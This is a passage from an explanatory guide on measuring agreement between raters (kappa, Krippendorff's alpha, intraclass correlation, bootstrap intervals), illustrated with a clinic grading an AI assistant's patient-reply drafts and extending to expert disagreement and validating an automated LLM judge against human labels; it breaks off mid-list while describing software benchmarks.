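The critics also have experimental evidence. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much of the agreement came from guessing. They grouped the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs. When they changed the mix of correct answers from 50:50 to 99:1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, although true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Percent agreement overestimated reliability by 13 points on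 average, but it tracked reliability best from session to session. AC1 came second, and kappa and alpha came last.

This experiment may make percent agreement look more reliable for the clinic than it is. Zhao and colleagues built the lopsided sessions afterwards from individual judgments, so their raters couldn't have learned that one answer was nearly always right. The clinic's raters know that most drafts are fine, and two tired clinicians can agree on 95% of them by passing everything. The researchers ask for more experiments to test their result.

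Kowalska and colleagues recommend keeping kappa and reporting other figures beside it, which suits the clinic best. The clinic should publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate the rest, and give percent agreement, kappa and agreement on fails in the text. The 40% agreement on fails is the most informative figure in the table for a team searching for rare, dangerous replies. But it is based on only 25 fail labels, so the clinic should also have the raters label a batch with more failures.

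### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who both label every reply. Krippendorff's alpha, which the VERA-MH researchers used for their three clinicians, works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. Its formula is:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha pools the labels from all raters and defines expected disagreement as the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. The routine batch has 200 labels, 175 passes and 25 fails, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199) = 0.2198. The observed disagreement is 0.15, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.15 / 0.2198 = 0.32. In the difficult batch, with 105 passes and 95 fails, the expected disagreement is 0.5013 and alpha is 0.70. Rare failures lower alpha as much as they lower kappa, so switching between the two doesn't avoid the paradox.

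Kappa can also rise when one rater is much stricter than the other, an effect that alpha reduces by pooling the two raters' answers. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60 cases out of 100. In the first table, they say yes to 70 and 60 cases, and kappa and alpha are both 0.13. In the second, they say yes to 30 and 60 cases, and kappa rises to 0.26 while alpha rises to 0.20.

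A small example shows how alpha handles missing ratings. Three clinicians label replies from a shared set of six, and a dash means the clinician didn't label that reply.

| Reply | First clinician | Second clinician | Third clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Fail | Fail | – |
| 4 | Pass | – | Fail |
| 5 | – | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | Fail | – | – |

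Reply 6 drops out because its only label has no other label to compare it with. That leaves 12 labels, eight passes and four fails. Each label's score is the share of the reply's other labels that differ from it. In reply 2, each pass differs from one of the two others and scores 0.5, and the fail differs from both and scores 1, for a total of 2. Reply 4 also totals 2. The observed disagreement is 4 / 12 = 0.333, the expected disagreement is 2 × 8 × 4 / (12 × 11) = 0.485, and alpha is 0.31.

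The clinic has to decide whether to treat "can't tell" as a label or as missing data. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how people and AI models diagnose pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring, kept "not applicable" as an ordinary label because recognising that the evidence is insufficient is itself a judgment. The same reasoning applies to a clinician who says that the patient's message is too vague to grade, so the clinic should record a dash only when it did not ask the clinician for a grade.

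### Ordered labels and more than two raters

Suppose the clinic uses three labels: unsafe, needs editing and ready to send. It is much worse for raters to disagree between "unsafe" and "ready to send" than between either of those and "needs editing", but ordinary kappa treats these disagreements alike. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily when the labels are further apart. With quadratic weights, the usual choice for scores, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

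In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, two clinicians agree that 20 are unsafe, 30 need editing and 20 are ready to send, and they disagree on the other 30. If all 30 disagreements are between neighbouring labels, spread evenly, ordinary kappa is 0.54 and weighted kappa, using squared distances between labels, is 0.73. If all 30 are between "unsafe" and "ready to send", ordinary kappa is almost unchanged at 0.55, but weighted kappa falls to 0.14. Alpha can use the same squared distances, which gives 0.73 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

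Fleiss' kappa is commonly used for three or more raters and unordered labels. Different people can rate different replies, as long as each reply gets the same number of labels. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree on a reply, averaged over all replies. Suppose three clinicians all pass 80 replies and all fail four, while ten replies get two passes and six get one. A unanimous reply scores 1 and a split reply scores a third, since one pair in three agrees, so the average is 0.893. Passes make up 88.7% of all labels, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.799, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.47, because the two measures hardly differ when there are many replies and no missing labels.

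The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the appropriate measure of agreement for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. The 0.586 for how well researchers repeated their own earlier ratings is an ICC. The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values.

One choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. If one doctor scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they rank the replies identically, and the consistency ICC is 1. But the second doctor is always a point more generous. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, which had three evaluators score chatbots' answers to dental patients, gives the formula for absolute agreement:

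ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (R − 1) × MSE + R × (MSR − MSE) / n)

Here n is the number of replies and R the number of raters. The mean squares MSB, MSR and MSE measure the variation between replies, the variation between raters, and the remaining variation. For the two doctors they are 3.33, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1) = 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that a gap between the consistency and absolute versions indicates a systematic difference between raters. The clinic could then look for the lenient doctor.

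The other choice is whether to report the reliability of one rater's scores or of the raters' average. Khoury, Rokhshad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, had three evaluators score the overall quality of 100 AI-written information sheets about children's mouth conditions. The same scores gave a reliability of 0.236 for a single evaluator (ICC(2,1)) and 0.481 for the average of three (ICC(2,3)). They also removed a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 that they had reported earlier, which would have suggested near-perfect agreement.

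Weighted kappa and the ICC usually give similar values. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two experts scored AI answers about medicines. Over 324 pairs of ratings, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.827 and the ICC was 0.828. Ordinary kappa was slightly lower at 0.804, although every disagreement was within one point.

| Type of rating | Two raters | Three or more raters | Some ratings missing |
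|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, the better of two, or other unordered labels | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa or alpha | Alpha |
| Ordered labels | Weighted kappa | Alpha with ordered distances | Alpha with ordered distances |
| Numerical scores | ICC | ICC | Alpha with squared distances |

Anyone who reports an ICC should say which version they used. Koo and Li recommend reporting the statistical model, whether the figure is for one rater or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows their guideline.

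### How averaging helps

If the clinic averages several raters' scores for each reply, part of their random error cancels out. Think of each score as the reply's true quality plus the rater's error, and set the total variation in one rater's scores to 1. A single-rater reliability of r means that true quality accounts for r of this variation and error for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the variation in true quality unchanged and divides the error part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r) / k), which simplifies to:

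reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, first published in 1910. For Khoury and colleagues' evaluators, it gives 3 × 0.236 / (1 + 2 × 0.236) = 0.481, exactly the reported figure. Rearranging it shows how many raters the clinic would need for an average with a reliability of 0.80:

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 |
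| 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.236 | 13 |
| 0.09 | 41 |

At $5 a review, ten clinicians would cost $50 per reply and 41 would cost $205. If one rater's reliability is 0.09, rewriting the question is almost certainly cheaper than hiring 40 more people. Doubling the reliability to 0.18 would cut the number of raters needed from 41 to 19.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against real ratings. In an older dataset, 13 people had rated how similar 353 pairs of words were, with a reliability of 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13. The researchers collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared them. Reliability across the sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability rose with the number of raters, so a clinic can use a small pilot to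 estimate roughly how many raters it needs.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure, which describes the labelling process, and the figure for the average, which describes the data people will use. Otherwise, a team can use a large panel to conceal a poor rating task. The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. At the time of the paper, they knew of no equivalent for majority votes on pass/fail labels.

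The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the clinic's doctors rate confident-sounding drafts too generously, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error, and the ICC counts it as a real difference in quality because the doctors share it. Averaging also can't settle a dispute about what a good reply should do.

### How certain the figure is

Kappa calculated from 100 replies is an estimate, and another 100 replies would give a different value. The clinic can find out how different by resampling its own data, a method called the bootstrap:

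1. Draw 100 replies at random from the 100, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the raters' labels for a reply together.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the values. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

The interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.6 for the routine batch. For the difficult batch it runs from about 0.55 to 0.85, because that batch has far more replies that provide evidence of how the raters handle failures. Quadrupling the number of replies would roughly halve either interval. Khoury and colleagues drew 20,000 such samples, and their interval for a single evaluator's reliability still ran from 0.10 to 0.37. Drawing more samples makes the calculation steadier, but narrowing the interval requires more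 rated outputs.

The clinic should resample independent units, so if the batch contains several replies to the same patient, it should resample patients and keep each patient's replies together. Kowalska and colleagues make the same point about dogs, whose two eyes tend to be alike, and warn that treating related cases as independent makes an interval too narrow. Resampling replies also leaves the raters fixed, so another pair of clinicians could have a kappa outside the interval.

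### Where the cut-offs come from

Many teams want a single cutoff for acceptable agreement. On the best-known scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of up to 0.20 is slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* presents this scale alongside Altman's later version, which keeps the same divisions but labels the lowest band poor and the highest very good.

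Other fields use other thresholds. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* calls 0.60 an industry standard but notes in a footnote that many texts argue for 0.80. *Agreement Is Not Validity* uses a threshold of 0.70, chosen in advance following earlier work in its field, and says it isn't universal. Users of alpha commonly rely on labels at 0.80 or above and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. For the ICC, Koo and Li call anything below 0.5 poor and anything above 0.9 excellent. None of these scales applies to AC1, whose values are usually higher than kappa's for the same data, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

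A fixed cut-off also ignores the effect of label frequencies. Suppose two raters are equally accurate on good and bad replies and make independent mistakes. If half the replies are bad and each rater is right with probability a, their expected kappa is (2a − 1)². If only one reply in ten is bad, the same raters get a much lower kappa:

| Accuracy of each rater | Kappa if half the replies are bad | Kappa if one in ten is bad |
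|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 92% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Raters who are right 95% of the time would meet an agreement standard of 0.80 in a batch where half the replies are bad, but would barely reach 0.60 in one where 10% are bad. The lower value at least partly reflects less reliable fail labels. Out of 100 replies with ten bad ones, such a rater correctly fails nine or ten and wrongly fails about five, so a third of the fail labels are wrong. If half the replies were bad, only about one fail label in 20 would be wrong.

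The clinic would do better to start from the error it can tolerate and work out the agreement it needs. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) did this for experts who timed events on video. They took 300 reference times and simulated 4,900 raters with known errors to find how much error a given level of agreement implies. The table above gives a simple version of this calculation for pass/fail labels. If the clinic can accept one wrong label in 20 and half the replies in its test batch are bad, it should require a kappa of about 0.80. If few of the replies are bad, the same tolerance corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60.

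### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is agreement between raters, and validity is agreement with a correct answer. The table of accuracies connected the two only under the assumption that the raters' mistakes were independent. Without that assumption, even perfect agreement is very little evidence of validity. Two clinicians who fail every draft longer than 150 words and pass the rest will have a kappa of 1, whether or not the long drafts are dangerous.

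Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two raters give opposite labels to a reply that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. The clinicians disagreed about 15 of the 100 routine replies, so at least 15 of their 200 labels are wrong and their average accuracy can't exceed 92.5%. Their agreement on the other 85 doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, since they could both be wrong about any of those replies.

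In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, raters often made the same mistake when the task was hard. On the most difficult comparisons, where the bars differed by a single pixel, two raters gave the same answer 52% of the time, and both were wrong in more than a third of those cases. AI models can share mistakes too, so *Agreement Is Not Validity* measured models' agreement with human raters as well as with one another.

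To learn whether its raters are right, the clinic needs evidence from outside the panel. For the patient with the sore calf, that could be a later scan for a clot, or a guideline on how soon someone with those symptoms needs to be seen. The scan alone isn't enough to grade the reply, because advising urgent care can be correct even if there is no clot. For tone, the clinic could ask the patients who received the replies, since two doctors can agree that a message is reassuring even though the patients found it cold.

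## What to do when experts disagree

When two clinicians give the same draft opposite labels, one of them may have misread it, the rubric may be unclear, or they may want different things from a reply. The clinic can't tell which happened from an agreement figure. Teams usually average the labels or take a vote, as if every disagreement were a mistake. Some researchers who tested this practice with psychiatrists think it erases real professional opinions.

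### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four AI models each answer 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The rubric described every point on every scale, and the psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

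| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Average score from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
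| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

ICC(2,1), the single-rater version, counts a constant gap between two psychiatrists as disagreement. Its values range from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers class anything under 0.40 as poor. When all three psychiatrists' scores are averaged, the values range from 0.223 to 0.556.

The experts agreed least on boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly a reply states an AI's limits and refers the user to a professional. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

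A steady gap between raters' scores can by itself produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but the ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed slightly.

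The three psychiatrists disagreed substantially about replies on the most dangerous topics. A typical score was 0.60 points from their average on replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies were about suicide or self-harm. The paper calls these the areas of greatest disagreement, but in its figures disagreement was marginally higher for replies about hallucinations (0.602 against 0.598 for suicide). The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

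The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed a reply that did no active harm. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and thought an AI that knows neither must say explicitly what it is.

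Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that averaging can't settle it. The scores differed in consistent directions, and each psychiatrist could defend a standard that other psychiatrists would recognise. On boundaries, A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a mildly over-directive reply. Neither psychiatrist thought that described what they had read. The researchers also doubt that discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible outlook when there may be no right answer.

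### Testing the argument

The criticism of averaging is convincing, at least for boundaries. The claim that the disagreement comes from three clinical outlooks is weaker, because only one psychiatrist represents each outlook. The study can't separate C's emphasis on culture from C's training, habits or reading of the rubric. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists could have constructed reasons for scores they had already given. Nobody rated a reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this last gap, describe their result as an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

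C's high harm scores probably mean that C saw less danger in the replies, not more, as the paper suggests. On the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, which would make C the most lenient of the three psychiatrists on harm and the strictest on empathy and boundaries. The printed version is more plausible because all three averaged about 4 or more on harm, and on a reversed scale that would mean they considered the typical reply extremely dangerous. These high averages also help explain the low ICCs on harm, since chance-corrected agreement tends to be low when nearly all the outputs are alike.

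The five-point scale for boundaries added to the disagreement by combining two questions. A 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that never mentions being an AI, diagnoses nothing and tells the user to see a doctor fits half of each description. C told the interviewers that only an explicit reminder earned a high score, while A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They would probably have agreed on most replies if asked separately whether the reply contained a disclaimer and whether it made a diagnosis. They would still have disagreed about whether a missing disclaimer matters, but that is one policy question, and the scale may have counted it up to 163 times.

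The psychiatrists also had to judge single replies without knowing the patient's history. B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people receiving the same reply. Jafari and colleagues consider this a limit that no rubric can remove, but a clinic can show raters the patient's record.

Evidence suggests that experts disagree more often when information is missing. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI replies to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians split on 28% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the only uncertainty was medical.

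Missing information is far from the whole explanation, because these categories accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. The gaps between the psychiatrists were large and steady by contrast, but the physicians may still have differed in outlook. An outlook that affects only certain cases would be part of the 82% that Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't attribute to either the physician or the criterion.

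### Why VERA-MH found more agreement

VERA-MH's clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77, while the psychiatrists' alpha across all factors was 0.147. Several differences in design could explain the gap. The clinicians read whole conversations, so they had to infer less, and they answered specific items instead of scoring broad scales. They also received feedback between batches and shared an employer. The conversations varied more, too. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, 31% of the clinicians' ratings were best practice and 24% were high potential for harm, so there were large differences to agree on.

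Since the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In an experiment, the psychiatrists could rate half the replies on the old scales and half on a form like VERA-MH's. If agreement was much higher on the new form, the old scales were a large part of the problem.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that received a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that received detailed guidelines. Because the groups were random, the third group's opinions presumably varied as much as the others', but its members agreed because they were applying someone else's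 rule.

Rating clinical replies takes more judgment than labeling Twitter posts, and no guideline covers every case. But the experiment shows that people who disagree on principle can still label consistently. The psychiatrists could keep their outlooks and apply a common rule, although someone would have to choose it.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic that she has felt low since her husband died in March, hardly sleeps and would like some sleeping tablets. The assistant's draft offers condolences, gives tips for better sleep and suggests a routine appointment in 12 days. Dr Moss passes the draft, but Dr Reid fails it because it doesn't ask whether she is safe.

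The clinic first checks whether each doctor is consistent by giving them the same 50 drafts again three weeks later, in a new order. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators repeated their ratings after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. Medical experts can be less consistent on hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis 53% of the time.

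If a doctor changes 20% of their own labels when they label the same items again, a second doctor with identical standards would disagree with the first about 20% of the time. Only disagreement beyond that level needs another explanation. At the clinic, each doctor changes three of the 50 labels the second time, but the two disagree on eight. Both repeat their original label for the widow's draft, so carelessness probably isn't why they disagree about it.

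Next, the clinic checks which doctor was stricter in each of the eight disagreements. Each was stricter in four. If Dr Reid had been stricter in all eight, chance would be a poor explanation, since two equally strict doctors would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. Despite the even split, Dr Reid failed all three disputed drafts about low mood. Three drafts are too few to prove much, but they suggest which criterion to examine. An overall average would have hidden this pattern, just as C's low average hid the high scores on harm.

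The doctors then discuss the disputed drafts. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) tested a structured way to do this with 36 sleep technologists working in panels of three. The technologists classified 10,349 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings and disagreed on 44% of them. They then took turns reviewing the disputed cases in writing, under pseudonyms, and had to cite a rule from the guidelines for each decision. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes remained.

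The pseudonyms were used because dominant or seemingly more expert members had swayed the others in earlier meetings. Some disputes in those meetings also ended as soon as someone adjusted how the recording looked on the screen. Written discussion doesn't remove all social pressure, because the technologists could see how the others had voted, so a resolved dispute may mean only that someone gave in.

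Dr Moss and Dr Reid each write down the rule and the facts they relied on. Both had read the patient's record, which has no mention of earlier depression or self-harm, so neither missed anything. Both cite the rubric's criterion about asking for missing facts. Dr Reid thinks the patient's grief, sleeplessness and request for tablets make it necessary to ask about suicide. Dr Moss sees no sign of suicidal thoughts, and worries that the patient might answer such a question on a Friday night, when nobody would read her reply until Monday.

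More discussion is unlikely to help, because the doctors know the same facts but disagree about what the clinic should do. The medical director must therefore decide, and sets a rule for patients who report both low mood and poor sleep. The draft must tell the patient that a clinician will phone that day, and it must include a number to call if the patient feels unsafe before then. The widow's draft fails under this rule. Dr Moss may still think the rule is too cautious, and the clinic records the objection.

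The last step is to add the rule to the rubric and have both doctors label 20 new drafts separately. They agree on 18. In the other two cases, the patient had written only that they were "tired and fed up", so the rubric needs an example of what counts as low mood. If the doctors had still disagreed on half the drafts, the clinic would have needed to look for another cause.

Other disputes will end at different steps:

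| What the clinic finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reverse their own labels as often as they disagree with each other | Tiredness, or drafts close to the line | Shorter sessions, or more ratings per draft with the spread reported |
| One rater is stricter on every kind of draft | A different idea of where the line is | Training on labelled examples |
| Raters rely on different facts | Someone missed or lacked information | Adjudication against the record, or more context on the screen |
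| Raters read the same words differently | A vague criterion | A clearer rule, tested on new drafts |
| Raters accept the same facts and wording but want different replies | Different aims | An explicit policy choice |

Using the wrong remedy wastes effort and can do some harm. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguished ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure, from disagreement, where raters may each be sure of different answers. They tested two remedies on ratings of word similarity and of toxic comments. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced ambiguity by 21% and 26% in the two tasks. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, perhaps because some raters who had been unsure became sure of answers that others rejected.

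Training works better when it includes the reasons for a label. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes a small trial with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. Those who read specialists' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasoning behind the diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their labels were wrong. The clinic can therefore use the two doctors' written arguments to train the next rater.

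### Keeping disagreement as data

Some researchers think teams should preserve disagreements instead of resolving them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 US raters, who varied in age, sex and ethnicity, judged every conversation. Removing 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, left 104 ratings of each conversation. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in India and the US.

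When many people rate each conversation, the company can distinguish one that 5% find unsafe from one that 45% find unsafe, although both count as safe under a majority vote. If the 45% are mostly people whom the chatbot insulted, a majority vote hides a problem the company needs to know about.

Calling in an expert may not settle such cases. A safety expert disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts helped define the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the crowd didn't know in detail.

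It is safer to store each rater's individual labels than only group averages, since a team can always group the labels later. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals respond to particular items, and less from rater characteristics. Jafari and colleagues suggest having experts declare their clinical outlook before they rate, and storing that outlook with each rating. In their own study, though, raters A and B both described their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, and A still scored replies 0.43 points higher on average.

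The main weakness of this approach is that some differences between ratings come from mistakes rather than opinions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. A clinic that preserved every disagreement without looking for its cause would count a tired doctor's mistake as an opinion.

A small panel is also a poor measure of how much doctors' opinions vary. If 30% of all doctors would fail a draft, three randomly chosen doctors would all pass it 34% of the time. The clinic can't pay for 104 clinicians per draft, so it should report "two of three passed" as a count, not as an estimate of what doctors in general think.

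The clinic still has to decide whether to release the assistant. Chen and Zhang observe that people who have to make a decision often need to reduce uncertainty, even when they have recorded it carefully. Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding before labelling starts whether the purpose is to survey opinions or to apply one rule. A survey suits a question such as whether patients find the drafts warm, because the clinic can simply report that 70% did, but the clinic needs a rule to decide whether the widow gets a phone call today.

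A team can keep every label and still have a rule for combining them. Jafari and colleagues stress that this rule is a policy choice, since it determines which errors the system makes. Suppose three doctors each reject 80% of dangerous drafts and 5% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would reject 90% of the dangerous drafts and less than 1% of the good ones. Rejecting a draft whenever any doctor objects would stop 99% of the dangerous drafts, but also 14% of the good ones. The clinic might accept those false alarms for urgent symptoms and use a majority vote when judging tone.

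Disagreement can also determine what happens after release. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review for the kinds of reply that divide experts most. At the clinic, messages about low mood would go straight to a clinician until the doctors can apply the new rule consistently. If the clinic has stored each doctor's answer to each question, a later director who prefers a different rule can apply it to the old labels without paying anyone to reread the drafts.

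## Checking an automated judge against human raters

Once the clinic's doctors apply a criterion consistently, the clinic can use their labels to test an automated judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

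### From labels to error rates

hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, because a judge with one narrow question is easier to align with people's labels. Suppose the clinic wants a judge to find drafts that don't direct the patient to care in time. It would take four steps:

1. Have a trusted expert label 100 to 200 drafts for this one failure. If 10% of drafts fail, 200 random ones would contain only about 20 failures, so the clinic has to search for likely failures until they make up roughly half the set.
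2. Divide the labelled drafts into three sets. About 10% to 20% are for writing the judge's instructions, which can include them as examples. Another 40% to 45% are for tuning, and the rest are for the final test. With 200 drafts, the sets could contain 40, 80 and 80.
3. Run the judge on the tuning set, read the drafts where it disagrees with the expert, and revise it. The cause may be a vague instruction, a wrong label, or missing information such as the patient's record. It helps to read some disagreements before letting software rewrite the instructions, because better wording can't make up for a record that the judge never saw.
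4. When the revisions are finished, run the judge on the test set. Each revision fits the judge more closely to the tuning drafts, even if they never appear in its instructions, so its results on those drafts will look too good. If the clinic revises the judge again after the final test, it needs new test drafts.

The clinic should report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real failures the judge catches, and the true negative rate is the share of good drafts it passes. A "positive" here is a failure. If the judge catches 32 of the 40 failures in the test set and passes 38 of the 40 good drafts, the rates are 80% and 95%. With so few drafts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 65% to 90% for the true positive rate and 83% to 99% for the true negative rate.

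What these rates mean in use depends on how common the failure is. For 10,000 drafts, the same judge would produce these results:

| | If 10% of drafts fail | If 1% of drafts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures the judge catches | 800 | 80 |
| Failures it misses | 200 | 20 |
| Good drafts it flags | 450 | 495 |
| All drafts it flags | 1,250 | 575 |
| Share of flagged drafts that really fail | 64% | 14% |

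When 1% of drafts fail, a clinician has to reread about seven flagged drafts to find one real failure. The true negative rate would have to rise to 99.2% for half the flagged drafts to be real failures, and a test with 40 good drafts is far too small to establish that. The number of flagged drafts is also a poor estimate of the number of failures, but the clinic can correct the count once it knows the true positive and true negative rates.

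Percent agreement would not show any of this. The judge agrees with the expert on about 94% of drafts in the first case and 95% in the second. A useless judge that passed every draft would agree on 90% and 99%, so it would score higher than the working judge in the second case, where failures are rare.

The acceptable error rates depend on how much harm each error does. Missing 200 late referrals a month would rule this judge out as the only check on urgent symptoms. The same rates might be acceptable for finding drafts that leave one of a patient's questions unanswered.

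### Why people are the yardstick

For many of the clinic's criteria, people's labels are the only answer key. If a judge matches the majority of a panel on 74% of drafts, the clinic can't tell whether that is good without knowing how often a clinician would match it. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual raters disagree with the majority too, so even a person wouldn't get a perfect score, and the highest score one can expect differs between tasks. A judge's score is therefore usually compared with how well people agree with each other.

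Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between two clinicians can unfairly favor the judge. Suppose four clinicians each label 80% of drafts correctly and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of drafts, and the majority label of any three is right 90% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will match that majority on 74% of drafts. It seems to beat the clinicians' 68%, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

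A fair comparison holds out one human rater. The clinic scores the fourth clinician against the majority of the other three, just as it scored the judge. The clinician also scores 74%, so the judge no longer has a lead.

### Three software benchmarks

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this correction to published studies of AI judges in software engineering. They reanalysed three benchmarks:

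- In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of code for content, conciseness and fluency.
- In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change. They scored how well each message described what had changed and why.
- In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

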